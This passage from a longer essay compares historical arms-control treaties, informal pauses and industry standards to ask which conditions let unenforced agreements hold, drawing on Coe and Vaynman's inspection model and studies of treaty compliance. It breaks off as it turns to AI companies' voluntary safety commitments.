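The two governments did not keep the limits exactly. Britain armed extra vessels after the Canadian rebellions of 1837 and 1838. In 1843 the United States launched the *Michigan*, an iron steamer several times over the limit, and Britain protested. In November 1864, after Confederate agents based in Canada had seized a steamer on Lake Erie and raided a town in Vermont, Washington gave six months' notice that it would end the agreement, but it withdrew the notice the following March. None of these episodes restarted the arms race. The governments later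 changed the limits by consent, for example to let each other build and train with warships on the lakes around the time of the Second World War.

The Rush-Bagot agreement limited warships but not forts, and Britain and the United States went on building forts near the border for decades. Britain also dug the Rideau Canal so that its boats could avoid the stretch of the St. Lawrence within range of American guns. So the limit on warships did not depend on friendship, at least at first. It ended an expensive competition, and by the time relations improved, neither side had much reason to resume it.

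### Battleships between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 required much more. It limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five powers also agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years, and they scrapped dozens that were afloat or half built.

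The rival states had no inspectors either. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) shows from government records that officials expected to learn of any serious breach from spies and newspapers. The British Admiralty thought it would soon hear if a battleship was being built, and the French agreed that nobody could lay a keel and prepare the dockyards without the world knowing. Battleships took years to finish, so a rival would have time to respond.

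Kaufman's finding that the United States missed most of Japan's violations is compatible with that confidence, because an extra battleship is easy to see, while an extra thousand tons on a known ship is not. Several Japanese cruisers were well over their limit. The Admiralty admitted that small excesses could escape notice and thought they would not matter much. The larger gap was that the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers. The powers competed in cruisers until Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in London in 1930 to limit them.

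Japan's navy had long resented the lower ratio, and officers who opposed the treaties gained influence after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The notice gave Britain and the United States time to design new battleships, which they began to build in 1937. A state that can leave a treaty lawfully has little need to cheat, and Japan left once it wanted a larger fleet more than it wanted limits on its rivals' fleets.

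Large ships are not always easy to see. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato* behind screens at Kure. Foreign governments suspected that Japan was building large battleships, but for years they badly underestimated the *Yamato*, which had 18-inch guns and was nearly twice the old tonnage limit. The interwar limits therefore depended partly on Japan hiding its ships less carefully than it did later.

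### Why inspection can make a deal impossible

Arming is expensive, and when rival states both do it, both may end up no safer. Coe and Vaynman argue that states still limit few kinds of weapon by agreement because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state can prove its good faith by letting the other side inspect.

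In their model one state may arm in secret while another watches. S is what the agreement is worth to the two states together, compared with having none. The watching state can use up to that amount to reward compliance, and it stops the reward if it catches the other side arming. Each period of secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes obvious at once, and the new weapon is worth G more to the cheater than its position after being caught and punished. If the work has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. An agreement without inspectors can hold if

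δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose that δ = 0.95, S = 5, G = 15 and k = 0.25. For a weapon that takes a long time to build, with a chance of success per period of λ = 0.05, the watching state needs only a 5 percent chance of noticing each period's work. If λ rises to 0.2, the watching state needs a 43 percent chance. Spies and newspapers could meet the lower standard for battleships, but no intelligence service could be sure of meeting the higher one for something small and quick to make.

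Inspections increase transparency (τ). Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because the inspected state could allow as much inspection as the other side wanted without losing anything. But inspection also improves the inspecting state's prospects in an attack or an arms race. Past some point, that state would do better to exploit what it had learned than to keep the agreement. If catching cheating requires inspection beyond that point, no agreement will satisfy both sides.

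Their clearest case is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his banned weapons programs, which he hoped to resume after sanctions ended, but he kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to contain weapons work. Inspectors who learned enough to confirm that the programs had stopped would also have learned how to get to Saddam. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

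The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can verify an arms limit while restricting what inspectors learn. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The final agreement limited access and used a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

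Coe and Vaynman's three settings (Iraq, the years between the world wars, and the Cold War) account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Because that figure measures spending, it does not show how often the danger of spying prevented an agreement. Officials who oppose a deal for other reasons can also cite that danger, so their stated worries are imperfect evidence. Cases that Coe and Vaynman did not examine in detail are a better test.

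### The test pause of 1958 to 1961

A nuclear explosion in the open air is hard to hide because aircraft can collect its fallout thousands of miles away. In March 1958 the Soviet Union finished a series of tests and announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain finished their own series and stopped at the end of October, when talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. Soviet scientists set off two more bombs in the first days of November. President Eisenhower said this released the United States from its promise, but he kept the promise anyway.

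No treaty backed the pause in nuclear testing, and it soon had no fixed end. Eisenhower announced that the United States would be free to test again from the start of 1960 but would give notice first, and the Soviet Union said it would not resume unless the West did. The main doubt was whether small underground explosions could be detected. Scientists at Geneva had proposed about 170 monitoring posts around the world, but nobody built them. American physicists then worked out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Los Alamos also secretly carried out several dozen experiments with chain reactions that released less energy than a pound of TNT, and American officials did not count these as tests.

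The Soviet Union ended the pause in nuclear testing openly, announcing on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, that it would resume. It set off the first bomb two days later. Within about two months it had carried out more than fifty tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons. Soviet leaders pointed out that France, an American ally, had been testing since 1960. The United States answered with an underground test within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

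Everyone knew at once when the Soviet Union broke the nuclear testing pause in 1961, but nobody outside the country had seen the months of preparation. President Kennedy later argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists busy preparing experiments that might never take place. His complaint points to a weakness in Coe and Vaynman's model, which assumes that a state loses nothing by making a deal under perfect monitoring because it would respond to a breach just as slowly without one. The Americans were slower in 1961 because they had kept the pause, so compliance had reduced their power to retaliate.

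The 1963 test ban fits the theory much better. Negotiators had sought a complete ban but could not agree on how many inspections each side would allow. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies, offered three. They instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from outside, and left out underground tests. Hall (2026) notes in *30 years later* that the nuclear powers went on testing underground.

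### A halt without a treaty in force

Those underground tests stopped in the 1990s. The Soviet Union carried out its last in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. In September 1996 governments began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. According to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, 188 states have signed, but nine of the 44 have not ratified, including the United States and China. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India and Pakistan, which had not signed, tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

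The testing halt has still lasted three decades among the five oldest nuclear powers, at least for explosions large enough to identify. The treaty's monitoring network already operates provisionally and detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than a kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). A state that tested openly could expect others to follow. The United States has the most to lose from this, because it has carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 tests, while China has carried out only 45. Experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

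On 30 October 2025, minutes before he met China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump wrote that he had ordered the testing of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". CNN reported confusion inside the agency that maintains American warheads and said some officials there planned to talk the White House out of explosive tests. Three days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions, according to Fortune (2025).

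The accusation behind Trump's order became public in February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the UN's disarmament conference that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. In the speech, which the United States circulated as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, he also accused Russia of breaking its own moratorium. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American tests.

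A seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's test site at Lop Nur, had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75 that day. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes a State Department official as saying there was very little chance that it was anything but an explosion. Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026) reports two other assessments. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that runs the monitoring network, said it had detected two tiny events twelve seconds apart. The network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far too small for it to identify their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a pattern that it said either an explosion or an earthquake could produce.

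Anyone who wanted to cheat could muffle a test in a cavity, as physicists had suggested in 1959. According to a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which Liang cites, the best result on record was in a salt dome, where the cavity reduced an explosion's apparent size by a factor of 70. In rock such as the granite at Lop Nur, the factor would be between 20 and 40, so a 300-ton blast would look like one of 8 to 15 tons. Near a known test site, where seismologists can compare signals with records of earlier explosions, the network may be able to detect a blast of a few tons.

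The same study found that tests below 100 tons are useful mainly for checking safety and developing simple low-yield bombs, while tests between 100 and 1,000 tons could help improve more advanced designs. A cheater would therefore want tests in the low hundreds of tons, which are large enough to be useful but might still pass for earthquakes if muffled. A very small test, if that is what happened in 2020, would violate the ban, but China would probably learn much less from it.

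The treaty would allow short-notice inspections to settle such questions, but only once it is in force. The United States therefore made its accusation without access to the best means of proving it, partly because its own Senate had refused to ratify the treaty. Countries can also agree to visits without the treaty. Kimball recommends voluntary measures at the former test sites, and *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was pushing for such visits in October 2026. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the talks will depend on whether each side can show enough of a site to prove that nobody is exploding bombs there without revealing how it maintains its warheads. The United States is also trying to get better at detecting small nuclear tests from a distance, and on 30 September 2026 its nuclear weapons agency set off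 conventional explosives underground in Nevada for that purpose (NNSA, 2026).

### The secret Soviet biological program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, sponsored by the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons altogether. It took effect in 1975 and had no inspections. A state that suspected another of breaking it could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

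The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose official purpose was to make vaccines and other medical products. At its height the Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases and used new genetic methods to make some bacteria resistant to antibiotics. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have produced tons of anthrax in wartime.

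Outsiders had one strong clue from April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. American officials raised the matter in 1980 but could not prove their suspicion. After the Soviet Union collapsed, researchers mapped where the victims had been on one day and found that nearly all were in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

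Defectors finally exposed the Soviet biological weapons program (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, fled to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Russian, American and British officials then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years. Some of Russia's military laboratories have never admitted foreign inspectors, and the US government maintains that Russia still has an offensive program.

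The Soviet Union could hide this program for nearly two decades because almost nothing about it was visible from outside. Only a few shipyards could build a battleship, and the work took years, but a factory can grow anthrax in days in the same kind of tank it uses for vaccines. The Soviet Union therefore needed only to keep the factories ready, with no large stockpile for anyone to discover. In a satellite photograph, such a plant would look like a pharmaceutical factory. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, λ was high and τ was close to zero, the worst combination for an agreement without inspectors. Governments also could not simply ban the equipment. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the general dilemma of restricting a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones.

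The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention would have been tempting even with better monitoring, because the Soviet Union had little to fear from exposure. Paul Scharre argues, in a book excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, that fear of retaliation in kind, rather than the treaty, deters states from breaking a ban. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain did not use poison gas against each other, but Japan used it against China, which had none. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks. Exposure might have embarrassed the Soviet Union, but nobody expected the United States to respond by making biological weapons again.

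Soviet officials may also have believed the Americans were cheating. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former US diplomat, argued that an American deception operation had fed Moscow false reports of a secret US program. If he was right, the United States helped undermine a treaty it was keeping. An inspection system might have corrected that false belief.

In the 1990s, governments tried to add a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and Wasil and colleagues cite its concern about proprietary information. American officials also doubted that the proposed visits would catch a determined cheater. Both objections follow Coe and Vaynman's logic, with commercial secrets and defensive research in place of military bases. Visits mild enough for companies to accept would miss most violations, and thorough ones could expose any pharmaceutical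 firm's work.

The convention is still awkward for their theory, which predicts no agreement in these conditions. One answer is that it was never an agreement in their sense, because one party kept arming throughout. But if so, the theory does not predict when states will sign. The United States and Britain could sign an unverifiable ban because they had already decided that the weapons were of little use to them while they had nuclear ones. They would have behaved much the same without the convention.

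### The withdrawals of 1991

Tactical nuclear weapons are those meant for the battlefield, such as artillery shells and short-range missiles. They are easy to hide, since a satellite cannot count warheads in a bunker. Verifying a limit on them would have meant letting inspectors into the storage sites, and a treaty would have taken years. But in August 1991 Soviet hardliners attempted a coup, and American officials began to worry about who controlled thousands of these warheads across a country that was breaking up.

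On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, roughly 2,000 of them, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. The leaders signed no treaty covering these pledges and arranged no inspections. According to the New Books Network, Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty from political upheaval can make arms control possible, which would help explain the timing.

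The Americans carried out their part, but how far Russia carried out its own is disputed. DiNanno said in 2026 that Russia had disregarded its commitments and had modernized and expanded its tactical nuclear weapons instead of removing or destroying them. If he meant that Russia cut nothing, that is too sweeping. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to more than 20,000 warheads, and most public estimates of Russia's are now between 1,000 and 2,000. Much of the reduction may have come from age and lack of money, and nobody outside Russia can check how many warheads it destroyed. But Russia had promised to eliminate nuclear warheads for its ground forces, and those forces now have nuclear-capable missiles.

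The two sides' incentives had changed since 1991. The United States had wanted to be rid of most of these weapons, which were expensive to guard and unpopular with its allies, so it would probably have lost by breaking the limits. Russia had more to gain from breaking them as its conventional army weakened and NATO expanded toward it. The United States did not retaliate for a long time. NIPP (2026), a think tank skeptical of arms control, thinks Washington usually keeps observing an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. In this case, though, retaliation would have meant rebuilding weapons that the American armed forces mostly did not want.

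That has begun to change. The United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for its submarines, a type that Bush removed in 1991, and Russia said in 2023 that it had moved tactical warheads to Belarus. On 5 February 2026 New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired. The next day DiNanno told the disarmament conference that American "unilateral restraint" was over, and said the United States might build new theater-range nuclear forces.

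## What separates the agreements that held from those that failed?

Almost any single case has several plausible explanations. Russia may have cut its tactical nuclear weapons because it had promised to, because they were old, or because it could not afford them. Comparing many agreements can help separate such causes, and researchers have tried to do this statistically for treaties.

### What the statistics show

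In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, a global health lawyer at York University, published the first synthesis of quantitative research on whether treaties work, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. As Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. The main analysis used the 82 studies that reported their results in enough detail to combine.

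The team sorted the treaties into six areas, covering trade and finance, security, human rights, humanitarian crises, the environment and maritime issues. Only the trade and finance treaties had measurable effects in the intended direction. Poirier and Hoffman write in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that many of the others have either failed or received too little rigorous study. This claim is more cautious and more accurate than their title, because a study of too few countries may miss a real effect.

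Hoffman's team also compared four treaty features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency requirements and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Enforcement meant a specific penalty that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose, such as a fine or expulsion from a treaty body. Members can vote to expel one of their own, so the category includes both external enforcement and organized retaliation by the parties. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement clauses, team member Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. This is probably because a country can respond to a broken trade promise by raising its own tariffs, whether or not the treaty mentions penalties.

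The result on transparency seems to contradict the theory of repeated games, which predicts that agreements hold better when breaches are easy to see. But as Iklé argued, detection deters nobody if no response follows, and few governments retaliate when another government mistreats its own citizens. Transparency clauses also differ a great deal. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai points out that the organization that verifies compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty carries out its own inspections, while most human rights bodies do not.

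The synthesis provides little evidence on many of the agreements between rivals. It covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the Rush-Bagot agreement and the US–Soviet arms treaties, and it could not measure informal pauses or industry standards. When nearly every country has joined a treaty, there are also almost no non-members for comparison. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results in the synthesis, with more child labor and worse human rights practices, but every country except the United States has ratified it.

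To compare outcomes as different as trade and torture, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is an estimated effect divided by its standard error. If a study of 150 countries finds that a treaty raised trade by 2 percent, with a standard error of half a percent, the z-statistic is 4. If a study of a few armed rivals finds that a treaty cut a weapon by 50 percent, with a standard error of 40 percent, the z-statistic is only 1.25. The arms treaty may have had a much larger effect, but the trade treaty scores higher because it has more data.

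Hoffman's team planned its main comparisons in advance, in a protocol called *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so it did not search the data for whichever factor stood out. Enforcement may still not be the cause, because governments decide which treaties get penalties and may accept them mainly where they already intend to comply. The timing raises the same doubt, since effects were largest around the signing of a treaty, much smaller at ratification and absent once it took effect. The team thinks negotiations themselves change governments through contact, publicity and pressure, but the same pattern would appear if governments signed because they had already begun to change.

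### Why do states mostly comply?

In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes made the best-known case that treaties do not need much enforcement. They started from a remark by Louis Henkin, another lawyer, that almost all nations keep almost all their obligations almost all the time. They thought nobody could test this. Iraq, for instance, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and nobody knows how to weigh the borders it respected against those it violated. They thought the opposite claim, that states keep treaties only when it suits them, was just as untestable. They therefore adopted the working assumption that states generally tend to comply, which they judged more useful for people who want to improve treaties.

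They gave three reasons for finding it plausible. Officials don't have time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, so they normally follow existing rules. States negotiate their own obligations and need not accept any that harm them. And governments feel bound by what they have signed, and react strongly when others break their agreements. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defense system with no treaty against it, the United States would have taken some military countermeasure, but a system built in violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defenses would have endangered all cooperation between the two countries.

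Chayes and Chayes blamed most apparent breaches on unclear rules, weak governments, and the time that social and economic change takes. A state that promises to cut sulfur dioxide has to regulate power stations and drivers, which it may not be able to do. Rules can be unclear even to a government that tries to follow them. In the 1980s a Pentagon unit checked each test of space-based missile defenses against detailed rules, but the rules were secret and often relied on design limits that the Soviet Union could not observe. The United States would probably not have accepted this practice from Moscow. The remedies, in this view, are clearer rules, technical help and consultation.

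The managerial school, as Downs calls it in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, considers formal enforcement provisions almost irrelevant. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had earlier replied that compliance is high because most agreements ask for little. Chayes and Chayes, who belong to the managerial school, give a good example. Members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the number of whales crashed because the quotas were too high.

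Downs and colleagues also tested whether many deep agreements exist without enforcement, as they should if enforcement hardly matters. They found few deep agreements among American arms agreements since 1945, apart from those made as the Cold War ended. They then looked at areas where agreements had deepened over time. Under the old world trade rules, a country could block a ruling against itself, and members authorized retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much larger trade reforms in the 1990s, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member objected. The European Community gave its court more power as its members integrated further. By contrast, a plan to protect the Mediterranean had no real penalties and almost no binding limits on dumping, and pollution increased.

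Some breaches fit both accounts. The United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons although the Washington Naval Treaty set a limit of 33,000, and Downs and colleagues count this as a violation. American officials relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. That looks like the ambiguity Chayes and Chayes describe, but the Americans chose the interpretation that allowed larger ships.

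The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Chayes and Chayes say that if breaches become endemic, the original bargain probably did not reflect the parties' interests. Downs and colleagues would add that rivals who can only make bargains that reflect their interests must give up deeper ones. Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. The two sides mainly disagree about whether an agreement can require much more than its parties would do anyway and still hold without penalties.

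Later research supports parts of both accounts. European Union member states break common rules both because adjusting is costly and because their administrations are weak. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, distinguishes benign problems, in which everyone wants much the same thing, from malign ones, in which interests conflict. Some researchers consider ozone a benign problem for the European Community, which met its targets quickly. Salt pollution in a river is malign because the upstream country would pay for a cleanup that mostly helps the country downstream.

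### The selection problem

Comparing countries that signed a treaty with countries that did not cannot show whether the treaty changed their behavior, because countries that would have complied anyway may be more likely to sign. Suppose twenty coastal towns consider a pledge not to dump sewage in the sea. Ten have treatment plants and no reason to dump, and ten have no plants. Nine of the towns with plants sign, and so does one without, which soon breaks the pledge. Ninety percent of the signatories then avoid dumping, compared with 10 percent of the other towns, even though every town did what it would have done without the pledge.

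A careful researcher would compare only towns that have plants, and the apparent effect would vanish. But if three of those towns had built their plants in order to sign the pledge, then the pledge would have worked on them, and this comparison would hide its effect. If the towns really differ in something the researcher cannot see, such as how much each mayor cares about the beach, she cannot make the right comparison.

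Political scientists have disagreed about whether Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement changes how countries behave. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for imports and similar transactions, and Beth Simmons found in 2000 that they mostly kept the promise. Jana von Stein (2005) replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that the treaty might only have selected countries that would have behaved that way anyway. Once she allowed for unobserved reasons for signing, the commitment had little effect of its own. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen countries and constrain them, and criticized the assumptions in her statistical model. They matched countries that looked alike before some of them signed, and again found a substantial effect.

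Both methods can give wrong results. Matching accounts only for features that researchers have measured, and a model of unobserved reasons depends on assumptions that nobody can check.

Downs and colleagues describe another kind of selection, in which the parties also choose what an agreement says. If the pledge had required every town to build a plant, most towns without one would have refused to sign, or someone would have rewritten it. Comparing signatories with other towns cannot show how well a stricter pledge would have held, because nobody made one.

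### The cases side by side

The table compares the treaties, pauses, standards and arms limits described so far. The harm rating shows how far one breach could defeat the agreement's purpose. The ratings are rough judgments, and another historian would change some of them.

| Agreement | Defection gain | Visibility of a breach | Parties | Expected duration of the relationship | Harm one defector can do | Funder or regulator | Outcome |
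|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Antarctic military bans, 1959–** | Low | High | 12, now 58 | Open-ended | Medium | None | Held |
| **Antarctic mining ban, 1998–** | Low so far | High | Dozens | Open-ended | Low | None | Held, untested |
| **Toothfish rules, 1990s** | High | Low | Dozens, plus outsiders | Short for poachers | Low | Weak at first | Failed, then recovered |
| **Krill catch limit** | Medium | Medium | 27 | Open-ended | Low | Ships' governments | Held |
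| **Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75** | Medium | Medium | A small field | Careers | Feared high | Funder, informally | Held |
| **Recombinant DNA rules, 1976–** | Medium | Medium | Many laboratories | Careers | Feared high | Funder | Mostly held |
| **Fission secrecy, 1939** | High | High | A few laboratories | Uncertain | High | None | Failed |
| **Fission review, 1940–** | Low | High | US physicists | The war | High | Journal editors | Held |
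| **14-day embryo limit** | Low, medium from 2016 | Medium | Many laboratories | Careers | Low | Law in some countries | Held |
| **Bird flu pause, 2012–13** | Medium | Medium | 40 researchers | Careers | High | Funders | Held |
| **Embryo editing restraint, 2015–** | High for a few | Low | Any clinic | Unclear | Low | Uneven | Broken in 2018 |
| **Mirror life pause, 2024–** | Negative for believers | Low | Few able teams | Open-ended | Very high | Some funders | Held so far |
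| **Internet protocols (HTTP)** | Negative | High | Unlimited | Open-ended | Low | None | Held |
| **Filters for forged addresses, 2000–** | Low | Low | Thousands | Open-ended | Medium | None | Often ignored |
| **Handshake peering** | Low | High | 2 per agreement | Open-ended | Low | None | Held, rare disputes |
| **Diamond dealers' rules** | High | High | 2,000 | Generations | Low | Courts, rarely used | Held |
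| **Responsible Care, 1990s** | Medium | Low | Over 100 firms | Open-ended | Medium | None | Failed on emissions |
| **Nuclear operators' institute, 1979–** | Low | High | All US operators | Decades | High | Insurer, regulator | Held |
| **DNA order screening, 2009–** | Medium | Low | Large suppliers | Open-ended | High | Mostly none | Mostly held, with gaps |
| **Rush-Bagot, 1817–** | Low | High | 2 | Open-ended | Low | None | Held, with lapses |
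| **Washington Naval Treaty, 1922–36** | High by the 1930s | Mixed | 5 | Open to notice | Medium | None | Japan left |
| **Nuclear test pause, 1958–61** | High by 1961 | High | 3 | Uncertain | Medium | None | Broken openly |
| **Limited test ban, 1963–** | Low | High | 3 at first | Open-ended | Low | None | Held |
| **Nuclear test halt, 1996–** | Low | High, except small tests | 5 | Open-ended | Medium | None | Held, one dispute |
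| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972–** | High for Moscow | Low | Many | Open-ended | High | None | Broken in secret |
| **Tactical nuclear withdrawals, 1991** | Low for US, medium for Russia | Low | 2 | Uncertain | Medium | None | Disputed |

### Which conditions recur?

The agreements that held differ most from those that failed in how much a party could gain by breaking them. In seven cases at least one party had a lot to gain, and six of those agreements failed. The six include all three in which breaches were also hidden: the toothfish rules, the restraint on embryo editing and the Biological Weapons Convention. The theory of repeated games predicts this pattern.

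Seven agreements held without backing from a funder or regulator, and in all seven the gain from breaking the agreement was low or negative. Another five held even though the gain was medium or high, and each of these had some backing. This pattern fits the argument about depth and the association that Hoffman's team found between enforcement and results. But the backing was sometimes weak. Biologists in 1974 could only guess that ignoring the pause would hurt their grant applications, and diamond dealers almost never went to court.

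The number of parties matters less on its own than theory suggests. HTTP has held even though anyone can adopt it, while the nuclear test pause failed with only three governments. Size does seem to matter when complying takes a little effort and mostly helps others. Networks save very little by leaving out the filter that blocks forged addresses, yet many leave it out, because thousands of networks cannot effectively punish one that does.

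How much compliance an agreement needs depends on how much harm one defector can do. Chayes and Chayes argue that treaties need only an acceptable level of compliance, which is reasonable for a fishery but much less reassuring for a dangerous pathogen. If each of 20 laboratories independently has a 1 percent chance of breaking a research pause in a given year, average compliance is 99 percent, but the chance that all of them keep the pause for ten years is only 13 percent.

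### Cases that do not fit

Diamond dealers mostly paid their debts despite large temptations not to, because the victim always knew who had not paid and the dealer's children expected to trade on the family's name. The 1939 attempt to keep fission research secret failed even though any breach would be obvious, because nobody could undo a breach once it happened. Visibility helps only if the other parties can still respond in a way that matters to the defector.

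The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had inspections, and penalties if Iran cheated, but good monitoring could not keep the United States in the deal once a new administration no longer wanted it. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors were verifying Iran's compliance when the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept complying at first, then cut back as the sanctions grew. Some critics in Washington doubted the inspections, but the Trump administration also objected that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts.

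The US–Russian treaty New START is a partial counterexample. Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments still said they would respect the treaty's limits, but without inspections it was harder to tell whether they did.

### Why the table cannot settle causes

Even if each of the six conditions is rated only high or low, they can combine in 64 ways, and 26 cases can cover fewer than half of them. The conditions also tend to occur together. Governments that badly want to break an agreement will rarely back it with penalties, so when an agreement with penalties holds, nobody can say how much of its success is due to the penalties and how much to the weak temptation to break it.

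The ratings for the defection gain have a worse problem, because historians make them after they know the outcome. If the Soviet Union had built a missile base in Antarctica in 1962, the gain from breaking the treaty would now look high. Chayes and Chayes make this objection to the theory that states comply only when it suits them, since anyone can describe an act afterwards as serving the state's interests. Independent evidence about what the parties wanted helps. For example, submarines offered better hiding places for missiles than Antarctica did, regardless of who kept the treaty. Such evidence is thinner for most cases.

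The cases are also not independent. Paul Berg organized the 1974 pause and supported the proposed moratorium on embryo editing 45 years later. Any collection of agreements leaves out the many that nobody managed to negotiate, and the table counts an agreement with an undiscovered breach as one that held. Writers looking for models also tend to pick successes. Greenspon's *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems* (2020) compares eleven arrangements, from the Asilomar conference to the World Trade Organization, and counts most of them as successes. He also considers how hard it is to enter an activity and how easily people can escape the rules. Both would help explain why a clinic could break the restraint on embryo editing.

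Comparing pairs of agreements that differ in few ways gives better evidence than comparing all the agreements in the table. The Internet Engineering Task Force published both HTTP, which nearly everyone follows, and a recommendation that networks filter out traffic with forged addresses, which many ignore. An attempt to keep fission research secret failed in 1939 and another succeeded in America in 1940, but by then the war had changed opinions as well as the arrangement, which makes this comparison weaker.

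Downs and colleagues discuss one of the clearest comparisons, from political scientist Ronald Mitchell's research on oil tankers. From 1954 an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but for more than twenty years ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast, the water that steadies an empty ship, so that it would not mix with leftover oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but nearly every owner installed them.

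An inspector in port can check whether a ship has the required tanks, but a discharge far out at sea is hard to trace. Ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The managerial school credits transparency, but Downs and colleagues reply that owners would have ignored it without the threat of detention. Because the new rules introduced transparency and detention together, the tanker case does not show whether either would have worked alone.

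## How have AI companies kept their own unenforced promises?

Frontier AI companies made most of their safety promises without the inspections or threat of detention that tanker owners faced. They have made many such promises since 2023 and rewritten several, so their record is the most direct evidence of whether these companies can restrain themselves without enforcement. The same three tests apply: whether the companies kept a promise, whether it changed what they did, and whether it held when they stood to gain by breaking it.

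### The White House commitments of 2023

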